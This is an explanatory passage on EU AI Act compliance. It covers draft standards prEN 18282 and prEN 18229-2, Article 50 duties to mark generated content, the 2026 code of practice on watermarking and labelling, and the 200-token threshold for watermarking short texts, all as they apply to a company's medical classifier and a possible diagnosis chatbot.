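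The two draft standards that matter most for defences are still in progress. The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, covers the same attacks as Article 15, according to the summary of its scope in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*. Public consultation on it ended on 15 July 2026, according to DIN (2026), the German standards body. Comments on the accuracy and robustness draft, prEN 18229-2, closed in January 2026, according to ISS, Serbia's standards body. The company can reasonably use the drafts as checklists, but they give it no legal protection until they are final.

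### What the law requires for generated content

Article 50 applies whatever the level of risk. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable way where technically feasible. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The company's classifier returns only a label and a probability, which are unlikely to count as generated content. A chatbot that explained diagnoses would produce such content, and the company would also have to tell patients they were talking to a machine.

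A voluntary code of practice published in June 2026 adds detail, and Anthropic puts the number of signatories at around 190. According to Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling AI-Generated* (2026), signatories use at least two kinds of mark where necessary, because no single marking technique is good enough, and offer a way to detect them. Anthropic combines text watermarks with signed credentials in files. Anyone can check a file for credentials, but only selected organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, can currently check text for watermarks.

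Short texts remain a weak point for watermarking. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that the code's drafters discussed a threshold with major providers and set it at 200 tokens, about 150 words, because watermarking can harm the quality of very short texts. Many chatbot answers about a rash would fall below this threshold.
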